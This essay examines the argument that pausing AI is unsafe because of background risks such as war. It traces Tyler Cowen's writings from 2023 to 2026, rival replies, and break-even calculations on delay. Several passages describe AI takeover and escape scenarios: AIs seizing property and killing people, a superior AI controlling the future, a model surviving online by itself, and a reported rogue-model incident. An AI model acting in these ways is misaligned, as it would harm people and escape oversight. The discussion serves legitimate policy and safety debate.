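# "The status quo is not safe": the background-risk argument against pausing AI

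## What Tyler Cowen argued in 2023

The background-risk argument is an objection to treating a pause in AI development as the safe choice, as people who want to slow AI down tend to do. Civilization already faces nuclear war, pandemics and political upheaval. A pause would leave those dangers in place, and more capable AI might reduce them, so anyone who proposes a pause should also count the dangers of waiting. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a well-known version of the argument in March 2023 on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out a related version mathematically in 2026.

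In this debate, an existential risk is the chance of an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A nuclear war with many survivors would qualify if civilization never recovered. Background risk is the danger that civilization or its members face whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in developing more capable AI, for a set time or until some condition is met.

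### The letter and the essay

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could "hold human-like conversation, compose songs and summarise lengthy documents", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). Within weeks the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known call for a pause, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute also said that developers should build powerful systems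 only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, and the background-risk argument is largely a dispute about that burden.

Cowen (2023) published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on 27 March, probably not as a reply to the letter. The letter is dated 22 March but began to circulate widely only on 29 March, when Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, linked to it on a discussion forum and Fortune (2023) covered it. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mention an embargo, which somebody broke on social media. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), describes Cowen's opposition to the pause as a position Cowen had taken a few days earlier. Cowen never mentions the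 letter in the essay, which addresses the more general question of whether to halt or slow AI at all.

The Free Press, an online magazine that reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, names Cowen as its only author, and the essay is in the first person singular. Even so, people often credit the argument to both Cowen and Tabarrok.

Cowen did not number his steps. Set out in order, they run roughly as follows.

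1. For nearly everyone now alive in America, two conditions have held: the United States dominated much of the world and kept its people relatively safe, and no truly radical technological change took place.
2. That calm is ending anyway. AI is a radical technological change, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may bring American dominance to an end too.
3. So nobody can choose to stay in the calm. There is, in his words, no "ongoing stasis" option.
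4. AI at least brings benefits along with the upheaval, including help with other existential risks.
5. If America waits, China will shape the technology instead, and no international agreement is available to prevent this.
6. Therefore America should go ahead, or, as he puts it, "take the plunge".

Cowen's opening claim that recent decades were calm is open to doubt. The economics writer Noah Smith praised the post on Twitter the next day but objected that people had been living with radical technological change for more than a decade. This objection weakens Cowen's argument less than it might seem to, because if recent decades were not calm, a pause would have even less calm to preserve.

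The claim that the calm is ending *anyway* is harder to defend. Slow technological change is one of the two conditions Cowen describes, and AI itself is what would end it. (He allows that biomedicine might too, but sets it aside.) Someone who believes a pause could hold will answer that pausing AI would make the condition last longer. For this condition, "anyway" follows only if nobody can stop AI, which repeats the claim about China and the lack of international agreement. The weakening of American power is the only remaining danger that is independent of AI.

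The background risk in the March essay is mainly geopolitical disorder, and Cowen does not mention asteroids or plagues. He writes that AI can help with "other existential risks", but he does not name them or explain how it would help. He is more definite about hegemony. Because Americans lead in AI, he argues, the technology might extend their dominance "just a bit more", which he considers critically important. Readers who think American dominance keeps the peace will count this as a reduction in background risk, while those who think a contest over AI makes war between the United States and China more likely will count it as an increase.

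Cowen anticipates the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that nobody has the option of staying on the ground, so the question is whether "we at least get something for our trouble". This works well against someone who thinks waiting carries no risk, but it doesn't show that waiting is the worse option. Suppose, for illustration, that building AI carried a one-in-ten chance of extinction and the disorder of a world without it carried a one-in-a-thousand chance. Neither option would preserve the calm, but the choice would still be easy. Cowen doesn't estimate either risk.

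Cowen argues from precedent rather than estimates. The printing press enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and, he suggests, contributed to Europe's wars of religion. He says anyone replaying history would still take the press "in a heartbeat". That seems right, but people can only look back on technologies that humanity survived. The precedent is therefore good evidence that disruptive technologies can be worth a great deal of bloodshed, but much weaker evidence about a technology that might kill everyone.

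Cowen points out that governments cannot revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine, and infers that they will not agree on AI either. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute answered the worry about competitors by arguing that six months is too short for other countries to catch up, that the pause covers only the largest training runs, and that nobody wins by developing a system that may be uncontrollable. It also offered its own precedent, the scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules, and then resumed. To some extent the two sides have pauses of different lengths in mind. America might lose little of its lead in six months, but a country that halted alone and indefinitely could lose everything Cowen hopes to gain.

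### Radical agnosticism

In the same essay, Cowen makes a separate argument that readers often conflate with the first. He holds that nobody can foresee the longer-run effects of a radical technology, just as nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow. He concludes that the right attitude to forecasts of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, and he declines to argue with the forecasters on their own terms. He thinks they become gloomy because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to spell out how the parts of a complicated future would fit together. The longer people talk about the future from a blank slate, then, the more pessimistic they get. He still favours work on alignment, meaning the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and has funded some of it.

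Radical agnosticism is about how likely an AI catastrophe is, while the background-risk argument is about how safe the world would be without AI, so a person can hold either one alone. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 5% with AI and 15% without it, because of war and engineered disease. She has a background-risk case for going ahead, but her willingness to forecast means she is no agnostic. A radical agnostic, who distrusts every long-range story about machines, might still think the world without AI would be peaceful for centuries and so see no significant background risk.

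Agnosticism also does not settle what to do, and Cowen seems aware of this. He introduces the claim about stasis because a reader who accepted the uncertainty "still might ask" whether to halt. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander treated the essay as an argument from uncertainty to safety, an inference he called the "safe uncertainty fallacy".

The two arguments are in tension. If no one can foresee where AI leads, then no one can foresee that it will help with other existential risks, or that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad", as Cowen expects. He could reply that he is relying on the general record of past technologies and not on any particular scenario. This is reasonable, but it gives up some of the agnosticism because it assumes that AI belongs in the same class as fire and the printing press, which a thorough agnostic would question.

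### The talk and the two columns

Cowen had presented much of this material three months before the essay, in an online talk for the University of St Andrews on 15 December 2022. In *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (Cowen 2022), he discussed the movement that tries to direct charity and careers to where they do most good, part of which concentrates on existential risk from AI. He said that war, especially nuclear war, was a larger risk than AI. He granted that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but said it might set civilization back many millennia with no obvious path to recovery, and the survivors could do nothing about an approaching asteroid.

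Cowen also considers the chance of a major nuclear war in any one year to be very small, but asked how long it would take for a small risk to come about. If the yearly chance is *p* and stays constant, the chance of at least one such war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Cowen gave no value for *p*. If it were one in a thousand, the chance would be about 63% over a thousand years and about 0.05% over a six-month delay. A danger like this, which accumulates for as long as one remains in a given condition, is called a state risk. A transition risk comes once, in passing to a new condition, and the usual example is the danger of building the first extremely powerful AI. A state risk of this size is a serious objection to delaying AI for centuries, but only a slight objection to delaying it for six months.

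In December 2022, Cowen used this point to argue that humanity's likely time horizon is too short for the prospect of colonizing the galaxy to carry much weight in present decisions, not to argue against a pause. He said he could see the case for stopping all AI progress everywhere if someone could do it with a magic wand, but that no such wand exists and the real choice is whether the United States or China comes first. His case for going "full steam ahead" therefore rested on competition with China. He added the idea that upheaval is coming regardless, and that AI is some compensation for it, in his March 2023 essay.

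After the letter was published, Cowen (2023) attacked the pause directly in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, a column of 3 April. He warned that a slowdown would politicize AI development, damage national security and could drive talent out of some of America's most innovative companies, all for very little gain. He also asked what kind of proof would allow work to resume, and feared that politicians would extend the delay indefinitely. These are objections to the pause as a policy, and they would apply even in a world without nuclear weapons. The fear of an indefinite delay does connect with background risk, though. A pause that reliably ended after six months would add very little exposure to war, but the thousand-year calculation would start to matter if the pause tended to become permanent.

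In November 2023, after OpenAI ousted its chief executive Sam Altman, Cowen wrote about AI risk again in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished. He called AI "no more dangerous than the many other existential risks facing humanity", and listed supervolcanoes, stray asteroids and nuclear war. These background risks are much broader than the ones he cited in March, Ukraine and Taiwan. The comparison does not support his case by itself, because AI could be no more dangerous than the other risks and still add to the total. His case also needs his further claim that AI is more likely to lower the total risk than to raise it. He argued that limiting the other risks takes better science, which AI can help provide, and that "our default path, without AI, is hardly comforting". AI might help terrorists create a bioweapon, he wrote, but it might also help to develop defences and cures.

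This is the clearest statement of the background-risk argument in any of the four pieces, and Cowen admits that there is no scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers total risk. He favors more intelligence and science as a general bet. In a talk the previous December, he had said that technological progress would probably make very destructive weapons cheaper, and so increase the number of people able to use them. If so, science adds to the background risk as well as reducing it, and the net effect of speeding it up is uncertain, which is a reason to hesitate over his bet. He was also "just not that optimistic" about alignment in the talk, because even a 97% success rate would leave some dangerous systems loose, but by November he was optimistic.

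### Robin Hanson's version

Robin Hanson, another economist at George Mason, also questioned in the spring of 2023 whether a future without AI would be secure. He pointed to the danger that people's own descendants will stop sharing their values, whereas Cowen pointed to war and disorder. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson noted that many people want AI paused until it is reliably aligned, and replied that "even ignoring AI, our default future was never going to be aligned". He assumed that human culture is very malleable, that over the last hundred thousand years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. On these assumptions, our descendants would soon hold quite different values, perhaps while we are still alive, and would be more powerful than we are.

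Hanson extended the point to violence in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). A coalition of AIs might seize human property and leave most people dead, but such "grabby" revolutions have happened before and "remain possible, with or without AI". Working adults could in principle kill the retired and take their savings. He thinks they hold back mostly because they fear being punished or becoming targets in the next such revolution, and much less out of inborn kindness. He expects similar restraints to work on AIs.

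Hanson's version of the argument has more in common with the views of pause advocates than Cowen's does, because successors with alien values displace the people alive now in both futures. The disagreement is then about degree. Hanson concedes that in the default future older minds might be able to retire and live off their investments, and that a single AI which suddenly outgrew everyone else would be less likely to respect their property. He also acknowledges that people expect human descendants to be far less likely than AIs to kill the generations before them. He tells them, "Ask yourself how sure you are of that," though a person can be fairly sure of it without being certain.

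Hanson's argument has a weakness similar to Cowen's. In an earlier post, *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) named an economy dominated by AI as the most likely cause of a jump in growth like the fiftyfold acceleration. Without AI, there is much less reason to expect rapidly diverging descendants. Hanson does have an answer. He expects emulations of human brains running on computers, which could drive the same growth and which he regards as far more human than other AI. Whether a pause would allow anyone to build them depends on what it prohibits.

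## How writers worried about AI replied

Three writers who take AI risk seriously soon published long replies to Cowen's essay, each disputing a different step in its argument. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticized Cowen's radical agnosticism. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the period of calm was over but didn't see that as a reason to hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted even the point about the race with China but objected that Cowen had offered only two options.

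### Alexander's starship

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander summarizes Cowen's argument as the claim that AI will be fine because nobody can predict anything about how it will go. He calls this a fallacy, then considers three better arguments that Cowen might have had in mind. He tests them on an example in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth and nobody knows what it will do.

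Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill humanity, so people should stay close to that low base rate unless they have strong evidence. Alexander thinks there is no base rate for machines more intelligent than people, just as there is none for starships. Counting the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, gives an extinction risk of about 0%. Counting the dozen or so times a more intelligent species of hominid succeeded an older one, which in Alexander's telling always ended with the older one wiped out, gives about 100%. The palaeontology is loose, but he only needs it to show that the estimate depends on the choice of comparison. Cowen compares AI with fire and the printing press without arguing that these are the right comparisons.

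Cowen may instead mean that so many things could happen that any one of them, including extinction, is unlikely. But counting scenarios yields a probability only if the scenarios are equally likely, and there is no reason to think these are. The result also depends on how the scenarios are divided. The aliens might be traders, scientists or missionaries, or long dead. If killing everyone is one item on a list of a hundred, its chance looks like 1%, and a list of more than two hundred would put it below 0.5%. Splitting "the aliens kill everyone" into death by heat, by disease and by accident would raise the figure.

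The remaining candidate is a rule that anything unproven has zero probability. Alexander compares this to the reasoning of doctors who, early in the coronavirus outbreak, found no study of whether the virus spread between people and told the public to relax. He argues that someone without proof still has to make a best guess. His is a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, and he complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any probability.

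Alexander goes too far when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. This has the same defect as counting scenarios. "The aliens will kill us", "the aliens will trade with us and leave" and "the ship is empty" would each get 50%, although at most one can be true. Ignorance alone doesn't justify either 50% or "distant". His criticism of Cowen still holds, because Cowen tried to derive a low probability from ignorance.

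Cowen could concede the 33% and still argue that the calm is ending anyway and that China will build the technology if America does not. Alexander comes close to addressing these premises only in a closing joke that American society is superbly designed for strangling innovation and has at last met a problem that calls for it. The joke implies that America could stop AI if it wanted to, but he doesn't defend that claim.

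### Mowshowitz's aeroplane

Mowshowitz, who answered the essay almost line by line, doubted that recent decades had been calm, given the internet and the pandemic. He still agreed that nobody could choose to keep the world as it was, and in the spring of 2023 he had no hope of preventing GPT-5.

Mowshowitz objects to radical agnosticism for a different reason than Alexander does. Cowen considers an AI catastrophe unlikely because he treats it as one specific story among many. Mowshowitz thinks catastrophe is the general case and good outcomes need a specific story. He argues that something more intelligent than people, which runs faster and can copy itself, will by default end up controlling the future, and that most of the futures it might bring about contain little that people value. Whether he is right depends on how hard alignment is, which neither side can settle by appealing to uncertainty.

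Mowshowitz also responded to Cowen's aeroplane analogy, in which nobody has the option of staying on the ground. He replied that he would refuse to board even a plane with a 90% chance of landing safely, and that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would get to work on aeroplane safety and build a different plane. If everyone must fly some day, they have reason to use the time before departure well, but it doesn't follow that they should leave today.

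The example depends on two assumptions, that time on the ground makes the plane safer and that the passengers are reasonably safe while they wait. Cowen doubts the first. In his answer to Alexander, he argued that people can't do much more for safety until they have seen AI progress further. Aircraft engineers did learn a great deal by flying, but a test flight that crashed killed only the people on board, so the disagreement is partly about which AI systems can still fail with such limited harm. The second assumption fails if the terminal might burn down. The passengers then have to weigh the danger of fire, which represents background risk, against the faults in the plane.

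On China, Mowshowitz posed a hypothetical, using numbers he explicitly did not endorse, in which humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. He argued that America might then have to go ahead, but that it should do so knowing the risk was 50%, and not pretend that an uncertain risk is close to zero.

Even on these figures, whether haste is safer depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk and how likely it is to lose the race. If a slower American project would carry a 20% risk, waiting is safer as long as the chance of China getting there first stays below about 55%. If slowing down cut the American risk only to 40%, that threshold would fall to about 29%. A person can agree with Cowen that China matters enormously without knowing either how much safer a delay would be or how likely it is to lose the race. Mowshowitz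 himself doubted that China could make real progress on its own, as opposed to imitating American work, and he thought that talk of an unavoidable race made the race worse.

### Aschenbrenner's alternative

Aschenbrenner had debated Cowen at a conference of Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant programme. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he concedes more than Mowshowitz does. "We're taking the plunge alright," he writes, and the question is what to do on the way down. He compares the two camps to those of the pandemic, one of which wanted permanent lockdown while the other wanted to let the virus spread unchecked. He argues that the best policy was to speed up vaccines and take moderate precautions in the meantime.

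Aschenbrenner replies with the historical reasoning Cowen had asked for. He expects AI to become the most powerful weapon anyone has made, because it would be like having 100 million of the world's best researchers to help build a bioweapon. To him, the history of such weapons suggests that the United States must stay ahead of a totalitarian rival and that whoever owns the weapon must be able to control it. He recalls how close false alarms came to starting a nuclear war. Nobody yet had a convincing technical plan for controlling systems more capable than people.

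His proposal has two parts. The first is a crash programme on alignment, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. It would recruit the best machine-learning researchers and spend billions of dollars, which could be private money. The second is voluntary outside monitoring of the laboratories. Auditors would examine each powerful new model before release, and the laboratory could go ahead if they found no catastrophic capability. If the model could, say, help build bioweapons or survive on the internet by itself, and it also failed its safety checks, the laboratory would hold it back until the problem was fixed.

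Aschenbrenner opposed the six-month pause. He thought developers would use the time to prepare a bigger training run, and that alignment research was in too poor a state for a few extra months to help much. He also worried about raising a false alarm, because a country with a limited lead may be able to slow down only once. He thought a pause might make sense later, if there were credible evidence of an imminent threat and better research under way that could use the extra time.

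In a footnote he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over the following 20 years. The background-risk argument is much stronger against this estimate than against Alexander's 33%, because the dangers of a world without AI need not be very large to be comparable. He still calls 5% "scary high", and he bases his optimism on the assumption that people do the work.

He also has a good reply to radical agnosticism. Cowen had earlier dismissed forecasts of rapid AI progress because he thought nobody could make them, but the progress came, and many of the people who had predicted it were now worried about alignment. Their record should give their worries some weight, though predicting that models will become more capable is a different skill from predicting that people will lose control of them.

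It's less clear how far Aschenbrenner and Cowen disagree about policy. Cowen had already funded alignment work, and he never argued for releasing a model that had failed a safety test. They disagree mainly about how much effort the problem deserves.

### Cowen's answers

Cowen replied to Alexander within three days of his own essay, in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He called Alexander's post a "gross misrepresentation" and complained that it ignored history, China and his point that all this was happening anyway. Alexander did leave these out. Cowen also said that Alexander had neglected Knightian uncertainty, the kind of uncertainty, distinguished by the economist Frank Knight, to which nobody can attach probabilities. This objection helps Cowen less, because if nobody can attach a probability to an AI catastrophe, his "distant" is as unjustified as Alexander's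 33%.

Much of the post is about whether anyone could still turn back. Cowen pointed out that language models were already popular and cheap to run, had business and military uses, and were owned by several institutions. He added that there was "remarkably little panic" about advanced AI in Washington and that reading the worriers' blog posts would not change this. His observation about Washington has dated, since by July 2026 Axios' *First look* was describing a Trump administration that had "just come around to the idea of AI safety".

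Cowen also raised a danger that the three replies mostly don't discuss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, had called for governments to be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Cowen asked whether such strikes would lower existential risk, and whether they would extend to Beijing and Tel Aviv. A pause that needed this kind of enforcement could add to the danger of war instead of leaving it unchanged. This objection doesn't apply to a pause that countries agree to and can verify.

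In May 2023 Cowen made the argument on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode description, which Cowen reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers "need to make a more convincing case" and are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. In the conversation he complained that some 20 years of discussion had not produced a single model of the danger, and he invited the worriers to publish one that others could check.

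Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, Cowen predicted that the statement would produce more backlash than agreement, and objected first to the word "extinction". Yet the statement placed AI alongside other background risks, as Cowen himself did that November.

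By 2026 he had become more definite about the technology but had hardly changed his view of a pause. The Cato Institute lists him among hundreds of signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, bringing great riches and large-scale job losses. This is a forecast of broad effects, so it doesn't contradict his agnosticism about specific scenarios, but a strict agnostic would hesitate to sign it. According to the summary of a March column in The Free Press, America's enemies would not slow AI even if its own government did. In August he answered "Not much" in The Free Press when asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

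Cowen had also identified a US fiscal crisis as a background danger. The description of his keynote, reprinted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley* (2026), calls AI America's "plan A" for avoiding one. A debt crisis is nowhere near an existential risk, although it could weaken the country whose dominance Cowen thinks keeps people safe. In the same talk, he expects bottlenecks to limit AI to raising annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. Over 20 years, that would make the economy about a tenth larger than it would otherwise be. This would help with the debt, but it is a modest effect for a technology that he also expects to help against existential dangers.

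The largest change came in September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, which Cowen described as an episode of a powerful AI model going rogue. On Marginal Revolution he called for "a coordinated national and, indeed, international effort" to limit such episodes, and said it would probably be expensive. In 2023 he had seen no options for international cooperation. He still thought the alarm was excessive, and compared it with what he considered past overreactions, including those to DDT, the Y2K computer bug, nuclear power and thalidomide. Thalidomide is an odd example, since the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and the United States escaped most of the harm because its regulator had delayed approval.

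Cowen asked worried commentators to estimate how much cyber damage AI will cause over the next year or two, preferably as a share of GDP, and to point to market prices that reflect the danger. According to figures he got from a chatbot and posted on Marginal Revolution, listed cybersecurity firms lost 8–10% of their combined value in the days after news of the hack, then recovered most of it by early September. Insurers' shares had beaten the wider market since May.

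Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI is mostly bullish. They expect AI to become enormously powerful, which would be good for shares, followed by some chance of extinction, which would leave no one to collect the returns. Market prices may therefore be useful evidence about ordinary cyber losses but very weak evidence about existential risk. Cowen's demand for numbers is reasonable, but it applies equally to the background risk that is supposed to make waiting dangerous.

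### Does AI reduce the other dangers?

Cowen's argument holds only if AI lowers the risks that a pause would leave in place. Cybersecurity is a useful test because Cowen has collected figures on it.

Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution, cites an estimate by the reinsurance company Munich Re that the global cyber insurance market will grow from nearly $15 billion in 2025 to about $28 billion by 2030. The insurance broker Aon expects nearly 20% of cyberattacks to involve generative AI by 2027. Cowen guesses from this that cyber costs might also roughly double, rising about 13% a year, which he considers a great deal of money but "not the end of life as we know it". Companies buy insurance for many reasons, so the forecast is only a rough guide to what AI will do. His argument depends on AI reducing other dangers, but here he claims only that the extra damage will be bearable.

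The hope of a reduction depends on defence. Cowen gives two readings of the same figures. In the optimistic one, costs rise for some years and then defence catches up. In the pessimistic one, they rise until the economy collapses or people go back to living without computers. The optimistic reading is plausible, because a model that can find flaws in software can help people repair it as well as attack it. But a repair protects only the systems whose owners install it, and none of his figures shows defence catching up yet.

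Biology may follow the same pattern with higher stakes. In *Locked Down*, Leicht notes that AI developers are now applying the techniques they refined on software to the life sciences, where the same techniques can be used to cure diseases or design new pathogens. He also expects today's most dangerous capabilities to eventually reach open models that run on ordinary computers, unless somebody intervenes. A defence that works while a few careful laboratories hold the best models may not work once that happens.

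None of this gives a net figure for AI's effect on other dangers, but it does suggest that the effect depends a good deal on whether defenders get each capability before attackers do, and by how long. This is a problem for a general argument for speed, because a staged release that gives defenders access first might reduce background risk more than a fast one.

### Is cooperation impossible?

Cowen and Aschenbrenner both thought in 2023 that an international halt was unrealistic, and Aschenbrenner's reasons went beyond distrust of China. He argued that the nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating. An AI halt would be less stable, in his view, because better algorithms and chips make powerful models easier to build every year. If the leading developers stopped, a rogue developer could soon overtake them, so the agreement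 would become harder to keep the longer it lasted.

The diplomatic record mostly supports the pessimists. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. Companies have gone somewhat further than governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they themselves set in advance.

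The Seoul promises are weak evidence against Cowen. They show that rival companies from both countries can sign the same text, but his premise was about restraint between the American and Chinese governments, and the promises bind neither. Still, the lack of an agreement so far doesn't show that none is possible. Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that AI companies have begun to suggest coordinating to slow progress. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Such opinions are not the model Cowen asked for, but they make it harder to treat support for a slowdown as a fringe position.

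Writers worried about AI often agree with Cowen that one side should not stop alone. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026) reports that Alexander has publicly opposed asking AI companies to stop unilaterally. Decker opposes it too, arguing that the trailing companies would catch up and the leaders would lose the margin that lets them take burdensome precautions.

An option between halting alone and racing is to prepare for a joint slowdown. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", so that governments and companies could restrain development if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Anyone who admits that survival might require restraint in some realistic scenario, but refuses to prepare for it, effectively has no plan for that scenario.

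The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a more ambitious proposal in July 2026. It would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Axios reported that the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, while several companies in several countries would continue developing AI slowly. They would disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders could check their work.

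This is much longer than the six months that the Future of Life Institute asked for, so background risk matters more. At the illustrative one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a major nuclear war, the total chance by 2040 would be about 1.4%. But the plan slows AI without halting it, and weaker systems could go on helping with medicine and security. Its main difficulty, which Cowen identified in 2023, is that Washington and Beijing would have to agree to it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Axios that the plan was worth recommending even to an audience that would probably not listen. Another, Thomas Larsen, agrees with Cowen that the status quo is not safe, but he was referring to the AI race when he said that the world was "on track for this really scary status quo".

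## Whether waiting costs more than it saves

Cowen asked people worried about AI for numbers but never estimated the danger of waiting. Comparing that danger with the benefit of waiting takes only a few numbers. Background risk is mostly state risk, which builds up over time, while building the first extremely powerful AI carries a one-off transition risk, which Bostrom has also called a "step risk". A delay adds to the state risk but reduces the transition risk if safety work makes progress in the meantime.

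### The break-even point

Let *r* be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe that AI would prevent, and *T* the length of the delay in years. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the transition risk if people build the AI now, and *p*<sub>T</sub> the transition risk after the delay. If humanity goes ahead now, it survives with probability 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>. If it waits, it has to get through *T* years of background risk and then the transition. Waiting is therefore safer when

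(1 − *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>T</sub>) > 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose the transition risk is 10% today and the delay lasts ten years. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 99% chance of surviving the decade, and the delay improves the overall chance of survival if it brings the transition risk below about 9.1%. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving the decade is about 90%, and the delay has to bring the transition risk below about 0.5%. At 1.05% a year, the delay would not improve the overall chance of survival even if it made AI perfectly safe.

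The formula assumes that AI ends the risk *r* as soon as it launches. A lag before that happens makes no difference if it is equally long with or without a delay, because humanity would live through those extra years either way. It matters much more if AI ends only part of the risk. If the background risk is 1% a year and AI would remove half of it, *r* is 0.5%, and the delay reduces total risk if it brings the transition risk below about 5.4%. If AI made the other dangers worse on balance, *r* would be negative and waiting would reduce both kinds of risk. But a delay that handed the lead to a less careful developer could leave *p*<sub>T</sub> higher than *p*<sub>0</sub>, which would increase total risk even if there were no background risk.

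### How large is the background risk?

The risk from natural hazards is the easiest to bound, because humanity has survived them for so long. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. It concludes that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a chance below one in 870,000.

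Even the highest of these bounds is far too low to justify haste. At one in 14,000 a year, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces a 10% transition risk to 9.93%. The bounds cover only extinction, and a supervolcano might permanently ruin civilization without killing everyone. Civilization is much younger than the species, so its record is weaker evidence about that risk. Still, the asteroids and supervolcanoes that Cowen listed in November 2023 add very little support to his case. It has to rest on dangers that people create, for which there is no comparable record.

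The best-known estimates of those come from the 2020 book *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-author of the bound. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports that he put the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and from natural pandemics at one in 10,000. He rated nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). The nuclear figure is the chance that a nuclear war ends humanity's prospects, which is much lower than the chance that one happens.

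If AI accounts for 10 percentage points of a total risk of one in six, everything else comes to roughly 7% a century, or about 0.08% a year if the risk is spread evenly. On these figures, a ten-year delay lowers the total risk if it brings a 10% transition risk below about 9.3%. If a decade of work could halve the transition risk to 5%, the background risk would have to exceed about 0.54% a year, or 42% a century, for going ahead without the delay to be safer. That annual rate is about seven times the one implied by Ord's figure. But if the decade only reduced the transition risk to 9.5%, the delay would raise the total risk even at Ord's background rate.

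These numbers are one person's judgments from 2020, before the current generation of AI. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord warned readers not to treat them as precise, since they aim only at "the right order of magnitude". Spreading them evenly over the century is a simplification. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, considers it likely that new technology will make even more devastating weapons possible, which would put more of the danger in later decades and make a short delay now less risky. The review also notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across very different environments. AI might worsen the risk of engineered pandemics, the largest item in Ord's non-AI total, so it's doubtful that AI would remove all of that risk.

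### Growth as a way out of danger

The most developed economic argument against slowing down is about technology in general. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a world where the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. (Aschenbrenner also replied to Cowen in 2023, and Cowen commented on this paper.) Faster progress shortens the time civilization spends at each level. If some later level is safe enough, acceleration therefore raises the chance of long-run survival, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. If no later level is safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration does no harm. In this model, stopping forever also makes catastrophe certain, because any constant yearly risk eventually leads to one.

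The authors argue that later levels would be safe because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption to reduce risk. The yearly risk can then rise at first and later fall, as economists have proposed for pollution. This gives a real chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, which the authors think the evidence supports.

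In their worked example, the present risk is about 0.1% a year, chosen to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, standing still for ten years would lower it by about 0.65 points. A pause could make up for that loss with a fairly small reduction in transition risk.

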